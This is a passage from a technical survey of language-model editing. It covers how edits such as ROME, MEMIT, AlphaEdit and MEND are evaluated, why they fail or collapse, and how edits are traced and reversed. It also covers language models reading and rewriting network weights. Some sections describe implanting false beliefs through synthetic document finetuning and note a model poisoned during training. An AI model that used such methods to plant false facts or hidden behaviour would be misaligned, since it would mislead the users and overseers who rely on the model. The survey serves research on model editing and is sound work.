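This edit gets a perfect score under the lenient rules, because Paris is more probable than Seattle on the first two prompts and Seattle is still more probable than Paris on the third. But the edited model would answer "Tacoma" to the second and third prompts, so generalisation and locality are both zero by the formulas above. KL divergence measures locality on a continuous scale. For building B it is $0.6\ln 2 + 0.3\ln\tfrac12 + 0.1\ln 1 \approx 0.21$, and it would be zero if the edit had changed nothing.

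### Locality as part of the training loss

Before ROME, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trained an editor to preserve locality. Fine-tuning a model on a single correction tends to overfit, so that paraphrases fail and unrelated answers change. Their method, MEND, uses small networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better update. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a product $\boldsymbol\delta\mathbf{u}^{\top}$ of two vectors, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the layer's input and $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the gradient at its output. The editor takes these two vectors and returns two new ones, and the edited matrix is

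$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\boldsymbol\delta}\,\tilde{\mathbf{u}}^{\top}.$$

Working with vectors keeps the editor small. A matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, but the two vectors have only 20,000 between them.

The editor practises on example edits and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.1\,\log p'(y \mid x_{\text{para}}) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}}),\,p'(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big),$$

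where $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. The first term rewards the new answer $y$ on a paraphrase, which builds in generalisation. The second penalises any change on a randomly chosen prompt $x_{\text{loc}}$. On GPT-J, MEND's edits succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 80% for fine-tuning, and did about a quarter as much damage to the model's ability to predict other text.

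A random prompt is rarely close to the edited fact, so this loss gives little protection to the facts most at risk. For example, Mitchell and colleagues edited a small model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, and the model then named him as vice president too. Before the edit, it had named someone else as vice president, also wrongly, so a test that only checks for the correct answer would count an error both times and miss the change.

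### Damage that locality scores miss

Such cases are common. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the reference answer on only about a third of the locality questions in ZsRE, a question-answering dataset often used alongside CounterFact. They then inserted 2,000 facts at once with MEMIT and compared the standard locality score with a simpler measure, the share of questions for which the model's most likely next token stayed the same. The table gives both in percent.

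| | CounterFact, before | CounterFact, after | ZsRE, before | ZsRE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard locality score** | 89.3 | 87.7 | 38.5 | 43.4 |
| **Same next token as unedited model** | 100 | 76.8 | 100 | 43.6 |

Editing slightly improved the standard score on unrelated ZsRE questions, even though it changed the next token on more than half of them. The 2,000 edits were in question-and-answer form, so they may also have taught the model to answer in the dataset's style. A different first token can be a harmless change of wording, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", so the real loss of knowledge is probably between what the two measures suggest.

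Methods with similar standard scores can also differ in what else they change. AlphaEdit, which projects its updates away from stored facts, scored about the same as MEMIT on CounterFact (87.2% and 87.7%) but kept the next token less often (71.2% and 76.8%). A high success rate can't replace a locality test, because *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found no noticeable correlation between efficacy and locality across editing methods.

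### Letting the model finish its answer

Efficacy scores have a similar problem. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 ordinary questions and tried to correct the ones Llama 2 7B got wrong, using six editing methods and making a separate edit for each question. The edited models answered 38.5% correctly on average, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%. Two methods that store edits in added modules pulled the average down, but ROME reached only 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

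Most of the gap came from how researchers usually test edits. With *teacher forcing*, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer in place of its own, so an early mistake cannot lead to later ones. The usual test also cuts the model's answer to the length of the correct one and gives partial credit for matching tokens. Yang and colleagues varied these conditions on Llama 3 8B. The table shows success rates in percent, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

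| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 96.7 | 92.9 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 95.4 | 88.6 |
| The edited model decides when to stop | 47.8 | 46.1 |
| The prompt includes instructions | 55.6 | 52.9 |

For these two methods, nearly all of the drop came from letting the model decide when to stop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, such as the claim that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Repeating a correct answer is a smaller fault than giving a wrong one, and some of the gap comes from models that had learned the new fact but didn't stop after stating it.

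### Edits that reach too little

An edited model can also give the new answer without treating it as a fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", then added "not" to the prompt. After MEMIT edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of the normal CounterFact prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. When they instead made the edits with negated statements, such as that her mother language is *not* English, the model still gave the answer the statement had ruled out to 81.5% of the normal prompts.

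Much of this follows from how these methods work. They change an MLP's output at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". The model processes text from left to right, so its activation at that token is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore supplies the same value in both cases, and only later layers can take the "not" into account. The methods search for that value by rewarding "English" after one form of the prompt, with no examples where "English" would be wrong.

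But the failure was rare on another dataset, WikiCounterFact, where models edited with the same method gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts, compared with 77.5% of normal ones. Models may also handle negation badly for facts they learned in training, so a fair test should include unedited facts.

In a second test, which does not use negation, Liu and colleagues turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. For MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B, efficacy on CounterFact was 93.4%, but the model judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly.

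The same weakness affects *ripple effects*, the changes to other facts that should follow from an edit. Cohen and colleagues introduced a benchmark for these effects in 2023. MQuAKE, from the same year, contains multi-step questions that combine an edited fact with others, similar to "Which river runs through the Space Needle's city?"

Editing one association does not update the others because the model stores them separately. "Seattle" has its own key, and ROME's update is designed to disturb the values of other keys as little as possible. This gives ROME good locality, but here it also keeps the edit from spreading. The edited model may place the Space Needle in Paris but still list it among Seattle's landmarks.

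The river question fails for a different reason. The model has to retrieve Paris first and then look up its river. ROME chooses a value that makes "Paris" the next word, but that value may not produce a representation of Paris that a second lookup can use. The model might also retrieve Paris only after the layers that would look up its river.

The same limit appears in more recent benchmarks outside text. In *SAKE* (2025), which tests edits to models that process audio, most methods scored below the random baseline of 27.5% on connected knowledge after several edits in a row. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports better results from training than from rewriting a single association. Its method presents each new fact within a story and trains the model on multi-step questions. Over five successive batches of MQuAKE edits, performance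 on earlier batches fell only modestly, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall.

### Collapse under repeated edits

Damage too small to notice after one edit can build up over thousands of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two phases. At first, the model slowly loses earlier edits and some of its general ability. Then it abruptly stops working, and further edits fail.

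How soon this happens depends on the method and on how many facts each update contains. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly under realistic conditions. MEMIT did best with all the facts in a single batch, but no method they tested in batches reached 30% accuracy after 1,000 edits.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and tracked its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. With MEMIT, the score began to fall rapidly after about 1,000 edits and was close to zero by 3,000. AlphaEdit lasted until about 8,000 edits, which fits the earlier finding that its protection weakens after about 5,000.

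One proposed cause is growth in the weights. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the norm of the edited matrix, a measure of its overall size, from 105.5 to 20,947. Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific cause, based on the singular value decomposition

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term maps one input direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ to one output direction $\mathbf{u}_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. When the researchers kept only the strongest terms, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 63% of its GLUE performance. Random changes of equal size did the most harm when they affected the strongest directions. During 2,000 MEMIT edits, these directions gradually rotated until almost perpendicular to the originals.

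Their remedy, REVIVE, can be added to existing editing methods. It expresses each update in the original matrix's directions, as a sum of terms $\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}$, and deletes every term that involves one of the $k$ strongest input or output directions. This can make an edit fail, as the two-by-two example used for ROME shows. The original matrix had the entries 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so the Space Needle's key (1, 0) lay exactly along the strongest direction. With $k = 1$, REVIVE would delete every part of the update that affects the Needle. The model would still answer Seattle, but building C's value would change from (0, 1) to (0, −1). Real matrices have thousands of directions, so more of them remain available for edits.

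After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, models with REVIVE kept 86% of their GLUE performance on average. Collapse therefore comes well after the 8,000 edits at which it occurred with AlphaEdit, but locality recovered much less. For similar subjects in CounterFact, the unedited model preferred the true answer in 89.7% of cases. After 10,000 edits, this fell to 48.1% with MEMIT alone and 62.2% with REVIVE added, so about two-thirds of the loss remained. REVIVE also held the matrix norm in GPT-J to 163.5, so it is unclear whether preserving the directions or limiting the norm's growth did more to prevent the collapse.

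### Whether an implanted fact behaves like a belief

Even a single edit that passes the usual tests may be shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) define *belief depth* as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. These ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Each fact came with several paragraphs about a world where it is true, because a bare statement leaves its consequences open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of a year.

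For targeted weight editing, the researchers broke each description into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit. They compared this with *synthetic document finetuning*, which doesn't depend on knowing where a fact is stored. A language model writes 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that support the false fact. The model being edited then trains on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

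One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To see whether it affected related tasks, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact but not a coherent whole. Facts implanted through documents usually carried over to the indirect tasks and survived the challenges, although the most implausible ones were fragile. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

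This comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it was designed for short facts that link a subject to an object. Slocum and colleagues found that longer phrases made its edits noisy, while shorter ones lost the connections between claims. Using more rewrites of each claim didn't consistently help. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using targeted edits for complex facts than for simple ones, such as a changed city or job title.

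The document method also shows why direct questions are a poor test of how deep an edit goes. Using the same number of more varied documents greatly improved performance on the indirect tasks but hardly changed answers to direct questions.

Training on synthetic documents, in its basic form, also made models bring up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false story about a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, might mention the drug when giving advice about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and starting each synthetic document with a special tag reduced these mentions but did not eliminate them.

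Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of the edit in the model's activations. They trained linear classifiers to separate true statements from false ones, including implanted ones, and tested them on facts left out of the training. The classifiers detected most implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by the document method. But a classifier may be detecting a quirk of the training documents, so detection alone doesn't prove that the model treats a fact as false.

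### Traces in the weights and reversal

Targeted edits also leave traces in the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, recovered the inserted answer from an edited model without knowing the prompt. They took 600 matrices edited with ROME, placed each in the model, and trained other weights in the same layer to output its inserted answer. On new edits, the method recovered the right answer 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

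They could also undo many edits without the original weights by decomposing the edited matrix into singular directions and deleting up to 15 of the strongest. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest term was almost parallel to ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The table shows how often (in percent) the original answer returned and how often the inserted one remained, using the best number of deletions for each model.

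| Model | Original answer returned | Inserted answer remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Youssef and colleagues compared only the first token of each answer, so the true recovery rates may be lower. But nobody supplied the original answers, so the edited models must still have contained the information needed to produce them. This supports the idea that an edit can override a stored fact without erasing it.

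Youssef and colleagues reversed ROME edits by deleting the strongest directions from the edited matrix. On six standard tests, Llama 3 models did about as well after the reversal as before it. The findings of Zhang and colleagues might suggest that such deletions would damage a model, but Youssef and colleagues altered only one matrix, and after a ROME edit, some of its strongest directions come largely from the edit.

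## Language models that read weights and rewrite them

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use a fixed formula to edit weights at a location researchers choose beforehand. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose both the location and the new values. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to say what a network does, repair it, or write a new one. Astra could reason about the numbers but could not run a training loop. They call this *weight-space programming*. The language model's conclusions from the weights are the extracted explanation, and writing the new values is the transfer step.

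In some of the experiments, Astra received the weights as text and had to answer in a single reply without tools. In others, it had a Python session and could run the network a limited number of times. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, argues that these two setups are separate topics. A model that can run the network can also test an edit and correct it, so its success at editing depends less on how well it read the weights.

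### A stalled car and a looping language model

The clearest edit made without tools was to a small network that drives a car in a physics simulation. The car had to back up before jumping over a ramp, but the network always drove straight at the ramp and stalled. In one reply, Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), a replication of the work, reports that the edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the original network then takes over the driving.

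The larger claim concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that reasons at length before answering. It tends to get stuck repeating itself, a problem noted in its documentation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 7.9%, and 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra, which could use up to 50 forward passes on practice problems, traced the loops to one direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream. It subtracted that direction from 64 columns of each MLP's output matrix. Each column holds the 1,024 numbers that one neuron writes, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The score rose to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%.

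Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that this edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Takehi and colleagues had checked this with Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, and Astra raised its score from 6.8% to only 7.7% at best. Maier also notes that the post reported only one run for each budget of forward passes and didn't compare the edit with simpler ways of stopping loops, such as different sampling settings. With 10 and 25 passes instead of 50, Astra had raised the looping model's score only to 12.3% and 14.1%.

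### The same repair at the output

Kundu gave the Qwen task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with the same benchmarks and sampling settings. The prompt did not mention loops or particular layers. Claude had a budget of 10, 25 or 50 passes, each covering a batch of 64 practice problems. For each batch, it received accuracy figures, excerpts from the answers and average activations. This may be more information than Astra had.

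In every run, Claude saw from the first batch that roughly nine in ten answers hit the limit, nearly all of them repeating "Wait". It then multiplied the gain of the final normalisation step by 0.6 or 0.68, which shrinks all the token scores by that factor. It also made "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely.

The first of these changes is equivalent to a different sampling setting. A language model picks its next token at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores $z_i$ divided by a *temperature* $T$. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. The settings here also subtracted a penalty $p_i$ from the score of any token already used. If an edit multiplies the scores by $s$, then

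$$\frac{s z_i - p_i}{T} = \frac{z_i - p_i/s}{T/s}.$$

With $T = 0.6$, a penalty of 1.5 and $s = 0.6$, the edited model behaves like the unedited one at temperature 1.0 with a penalty of 2.5. Kundu applied the scaling alone to measure how much it contributed. All results in the table are percentages. GSM8K contains school-level maths questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

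| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 93.3 |
| Claude's edit, 10 passes | 51.4 | 67.4 | 48.9 | 39.1 |
| Claude's edit, 25 passes | 55.2 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 |
| Claude's edit, 50 passes | 58.1 | 68.2 | 54.2 | 32.7 |
| Scaling by 0.6 only | 22.1 | 42.7 | 45.8 | 76.9 |
| Scaling by 0.68 only | 20.9 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 79.0 |
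| Astra's edit, 50 passes | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |

Scaling alone produced about a third of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. It reduced exact repetition, but the model then usually rambled until it ran out of tokens. On MATH-500, 89.7% of the unedited model's answers ended in a loop. Scaling by 0.6 reduced this to 27.7%, but 76.9% of answers still hit the token limit. Adding the changes to individual tokens reduced looping to between 1.4% and 7.1%.

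Every answer the unedited model finished was correct, so its score depended almost entirely on how often it finished. The edited models finished far more answers and got 77% to 85% of them right. When Claude tried to improve Gemma, the score went from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference within the noise.

The 25-pass edit changed only 8,192 weights, and the 50-pass edit changed only 6,144. In the 10-pass run, a bug in Kundu's software kept Claude from saving changes to individual tokens, so Claude instead weakened the directions that favour "Wait" in the output matrices of layers 20 to 23. This edit changed 18.5 million weights and worked nearly as well as the other two.

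None of Claude's edits removed the internal direction that Astra had blamed. In the 25-pass run, Claude considered removing the difference between activations from looping answers and those from finished answers. It decided against this because the difference also reflected ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty.

### What a second successful edit does to the explanation

Astra attributed the loops to a direction written by two MLPs in the middle of the network. It predicted that removing this direction would stop many of the loops, and it did. Claude's edits had much the same effect without changing those MLPs, so the successful prediction is weaker evidence for Astra's explanation than it seems on its own.

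Bayes' rule makes the consequence precise. If $E$ means that the explanation is correct and $S$ that the edit succeeds, then

$$\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(\text{not }E\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(S\mid \text{not }E)}\cdot\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation has a 50% chance of being correct and that edits based on correct explanations work 90% of the time. If edits based on wrong explanations work only 10% of the time, a successful edit raises the probability that the explanation is correct to 90%. If those edits work 60% of the time, because the loop is easy to break in many ways, the same success raises it only to 60%. Kundu's result suggests that the second case is closer to the truth. Wang and Veitch ran into the same problem when edits to randomly chosen attention heads made a model more truthful.

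Astra's explanation could still be right, because both edits may interrupt a single process at different points, with the middle layers writing a signal that later raises the score of "Wait". Kundu found evidence against the simplest version of this idea: the average difference between looping and finished answers was nearly perpendicular to the output directions that Claude had edited (a cosine of at most 0.06). But later layers could transform the signal before it reaches the output, and the average difference is a mixture of several things, as Claude had objected.

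An edit can also succeed by bypassing the mechanism that the explanation describes. Kundu trained a network to drive a car out of a valley to a flag. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to swing back and forth, but the network always pushed right and never reached the flag. Claude diagnosed this correctly from the weights, and all five of its edits got the car to the flag in at least 99.9% of episodes. But in each edit, Claude turned one hidden unit into a detector that computes $\tanh(1000v)$ from the car's velocity $v$. Since $\tanh(10)$ is almost exactly 1, even a velocity of 0.01 switches the unit fully on, and the car pushes whichever way it is already moving. Four of the edits disconnected the other trained units from the output, and in the fifth, the detector far outweighed them.

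One lunar lander hovered and never landed. Claude rebuilt from memory a controller that comes with the simulator, and the best edit raised the success rate from 0% to 85.6%. Both repairs replaced the part of the network that the diagnosis described, so they would have worked just as well if the diagnosis had been wrong. Astra's edit to the car at the ramp was less drastic, since the trained network still does most of the driving.

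Wherever the language model can run the network, there is also the possibility of trial and error. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search and not from understanding. Search of this kind doesn't require a language model. Forward-only methods such as MeZO shift all the weights $\theta$ slightly along a random direction $\mathbf{z}$, measure the loss $L$ on both sides, and estimate the gradient as

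$$\hat{\mathbf{g}} = \frac{L(\theta+\epsilon\mathbf{z}) - L(\theta-\epsilon\mathbf{z})}{2\epsilon}\,\mathbf{z}.$$

These methods normally need far more evaluations than the 5 to 50 batches that Kundu allowed in the writing tasks, so Claude probably did not edit Qwen by searching blindly through hundreds of millions of weights. Blind search is a more plausible explanation for the scaling part of the edit, which amounts to one number. Someone trying a handful of values for it would have gained 14 or 15 points on MATH-500 without any theory of why the model loops.

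### Arithmetic and familiar answers

If a successful edit is weak evidence that the language model understood the network, its ability to read the weights has to be tested separately. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, with no tools and no names for the dataset or its classes. Ahmed ran most conditions only once and did not test editing.

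Claude was good at local calculations. One network had received only three training updates, and Claude estimated about three from the running averages that the network keeps of its activations. In PyTorch, the software Ahmed used, each running variance starts at 1 and by default keeps 90% of its old value at every update, so after three updates $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the starting value remains. Claude also found a real pattern in the output weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The weights for the four vehicle classes (outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9) had opposite signs to those for the six animal classes.

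Claude did not reliably identify what the outputs meant. Ahmed rearranged one network's outputs so that the vehicles sat at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude again found the right group of four, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong, apparently because it relied on the usual order of the labels. Output 2 is "bird" in that order, but here it was "airplane". An editor that used this interpretation to make the network predict "bird" less often would have suppressed "airplane" instead. Claude also named CIFAR-10 as the training dataset for three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos.

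Kundu saw the same habit when Claude read three small language models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, and answered "English" in all 15 runs. Kundu also added unused inputs and outputs to control networks so that their shape would not reveal their task. Claude was right all 7 times it noticed the padding and wrong all 21 times it did not. It could still find structure that does not depend on such guesses. In all 15 runs on the language models, it identified the attention head that copies earlier text using only products of weight matrices, and Kundu confirmed the choice by running the models.

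When language models read the weights of networks that play simple grid games, they seem to rely mostly on the first layer. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that Astra and Claude named the game correctly in 12 of 12 cases and that their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so their answers depended on the weights. But Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, produced a heatmap of the first layer with three lines of code and argued that a person could recognise most of the games from it. On three new games that Goworek and colleagues invented, Astra worked out the board layout but mostly missed the rules, such as which action does what.

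Astra was also tested on whether it could detect tampering by reading weights. In all 10 runs, it picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, so an engineer would know that the model needed repair but not what to change.

The networks that Astra writes from scratch are far easier to read. Its network for the game Breakout uses only 815 of 20,486 possible weights. Two language models independently translated it into Python programs, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. KBANN achieved something close to this with hand-written rules, where the explanation and the network match because somebody compiled one into the other. The Breakout result gives little reason to expect such a close match for trained networks. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra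 to write a classifier for handwritten digits, a task for which there is no neat program, accuracy averaged 50%, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design.

### Whether the readable part does the work

Skianis and Likas (2026) tested this directly in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* by splitting updates into a part they could interpret and a remainder. Four frontier models edited Qwen2.5-0.5B to make it perform a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, with no examples in the prompt. Each editor received 16 examples and could run Qwen2.5-0.5B up to 50 times.

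Models normally pick up such a task from examples in the prompt, and earlier work had found that the examples act largely by adding one particular vector, the *task vector*, to the residual stream. Most of the editors measured this vector and wrote it into the weights. In its sparsest form, the update takes over an MLP unit that was nearly silent. With $\mathbf{k}$ as a direction that detects the prompt's format, $\mathbf{v}$ as the task vector and $\alpha$ as a large number, the editor sets both of the unit's input rows to $\alpha\mathbf{k}$ and its output column to $\mathbf{v}/(\alpha\,\mathrm{silu}(\alpha))$. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $c = \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, the unit then adds

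$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{silu}(\alpha c)}{\mathrm{silu}(\alpha)}\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathrm{silu}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This equals $\mathbf{v}$ when the format is present and $c = 1$, but only about $0.01\mathbf{v}$ when $c = 0.1$, so ordinary text is hardly affected.

The completed edits worked about as well as the alternatives. Depending on the editor, they averaged 88.5% to 93.0% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the unedited model with all 16 examples in its prompt and 87.9% for LoRA. However, the editors often added correct examples of their own, which gave them an advantage. One editor fell below fine-tuning when its unfinished runs were included.

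If the unit detects the format, the edit should fail when the prompt is worded differently. With a question-and-answer wording, the accuracy of one editor's updates did fall, to 13%, while examples in the prompt still gave 89%. Skianis and Likas also measured how strongly the largest units responded. The median response was 6.1 for the task the unit was written for, 4.0 for the five other tasks, and zero for ordinary text, so calling such a unit an "antonym detector" would be wrong.

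Skianis and Likas tested the readable part of 47 of the 87 completed updates. They applied only the changes that fit the pattern above, or a simpler variant that reuses the unit's existing inputs. In 37 of the 47 runs, this kept at least 90% of the update's accuracy.

But in 28 of those 37 runs, the readable part was the whole update, so it had to be enough. It could have fallen short only in the other 19 runs, and it was enough in 9 of them. In 5 of the remaining 10, both the readable part and the rest of the update were necessary. In the other 5, the unit was present and looked as expected, but the accuracy came from the rest of the update, so an explanation based on the unit alone would have described the wrong part of the edit. The 38 updates that changed embeddings or other matrices had no readable part to test.

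Small updates also did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, rose by more than 5% after 5 of the 14 updates that changed more than 10 million weights, but after none of the 44 that changed fewer than 100,000. Some side effects did not show up in perplexity, however. One group of updates, including two that changed only 4,478 weights, lowered accuracy by an average of 13 points on the other tasks, which were given with examples in the prompt.

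### Side effects in image classifiers

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements, with scores for over 2,600 edit processes by five language models. In each process, the language model had to either move a concept, such as a bird species, to another class or correct a recurrent mistake. It did not see the images, but it received the network's responses to five or eight images that should change class and to 64 whose predictions should stay the same. It could make at most eight edit calls. The *net score* is the share of target images that the edit changed as requested, minus the share of other images that it disturbed.

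Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made 600 of these edits in the main experiment. They were free to change any weight, but almost always changed the final layer, Astra in 291 of 292 cases and Claude in 296 of 308. This layer computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the features $f(x)$ that earlier layers extract from image $x$. A typical edit picked features that were stronger on the target images than on the others, raised their weights for the new class and lowered them for the old one:

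$$W' = W + \beta\,(\mathbf{e}_t - \mathbf{e}_y)\,\mathbf{d}^{\top}.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ represents the chosen features, $\mathbf{e}_t$ and $\mathbf{e}_y$ select the rows of the new and old class, and $\beta$ is the strength.

The formula also shows where the side effects come from. The edit shifts the balance between the two classes by $2\beta\,\mathbf{d}\cdot f(x)$ for every image, including unrelated images that share the features. The first edit call lowered overall accuracy by about 10 points in Claude's networks and by 5 to 10 in Astra's. Later calls recovered much of this, but the networks still ended 3 to 4 points below where they had started. That is a considerable loss for one request, and it occurred even though the editors could check 64 images that were supposed to stay unchanged.

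### Training a network to be edited

Ropinski and Kranz then tried to make the networks easier to edit. Their *Edit-Ready Training* rehearses edits of the kind above while the network is still learning. At each step, it picks a concept, builds a temporary final layer $W'$ that moves the concept to another class, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_e\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(W'f(x)+\mathbf{b},\,t\big) + \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p'(x)\big).$$

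The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises the edited network for failing to assign the new class $t$ to images $Q$ of the concept that were not used to build the edit, and the third penalises it for changing its predictions on images $R$ of other concepts. Training then discards $W'$ and updates the real weights, including those of the earlier layers. MEND uses a similar pair of terms, for generalisation and locality, to train the editor, whereas this method trains the network that the editor will later change.

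The rehearsed edit is only as strong as it needs to be. If the target images favour the old class by an average margin $m$, and the edit should make them favour the new one by 1, then within preset limits

$$\beta = \frac{m+1}{2\,\boldsymbol\mu\cdot\mathbf{d}},$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the average of their features. Take $m = 3$ and a network in which the chosen features respond weakly to the concept, so that $\boldsymbol\mu\cdot\mathbf{d} = 0.5$. The edit needs $\beta = 4$, and an unrelated image with an overlap of 0.2 shifts by $2 \times 4 \times 0.2 = 1.6$. If training raises $\boldsymbol\mu\cdot\mathbf{d}$ to 2, then $\beta = 1$ is enough, and the same image shifts by only 0.4.

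Something like this seems to have happened. On one set of bird photographs, Claude's changes to the final layer were about five times larger in ordinary networks than in prepared ones. The table shows net scores for three of the nine settings and the average of all nine.

| Setting | Astra, ordinary | Astra, prepared | Claude, ordinary | Claude, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bird species (vision transformer) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
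| Fix a confusion between object classes | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Fix misclassified sketches (vision transformer) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average of nine settings | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Preparation helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit and made no real difference where they were easy to edit. An older method that rehearses gradient steps instead of direct edits did almost as well, averaging 0.71 for Astra and 0.68 for Claude, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. None of seven variants of the rehearsed edit did reliably better or worse. Two weaker editors did not reliably benefit from any of the training methods, and prepared networks still had the loss of 3 to 4 points in overall accuracy.

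## Why predicted changes fail to appear

Most networks have not been trained to handle edits, and edits to them fail for reasons that recur across methods. In the simplest case, the edit changes information that the network contains but does not use.

### Readable but unused information

An accurate linear probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that any later layer reads it.

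Suppose a network screens medical messages and one of its activations has two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$. $h_1$ is 1 for every dangerous message and 0 for every harmless one, while $h_2$ is 1 for half of the dangerous messages and 0 for all other messages. If the later layers compute the risk as $0 \cdot h_1 + 3h_2$, the network catches half of the dangerous messages, while a probe on $h_1$ catches all of them. Changing $h_1$ does not correct the answer for a missed message, because its weight is zero. Setting $h_2$ to 1 does, although $h_2$ is the poorer indicator of danger.

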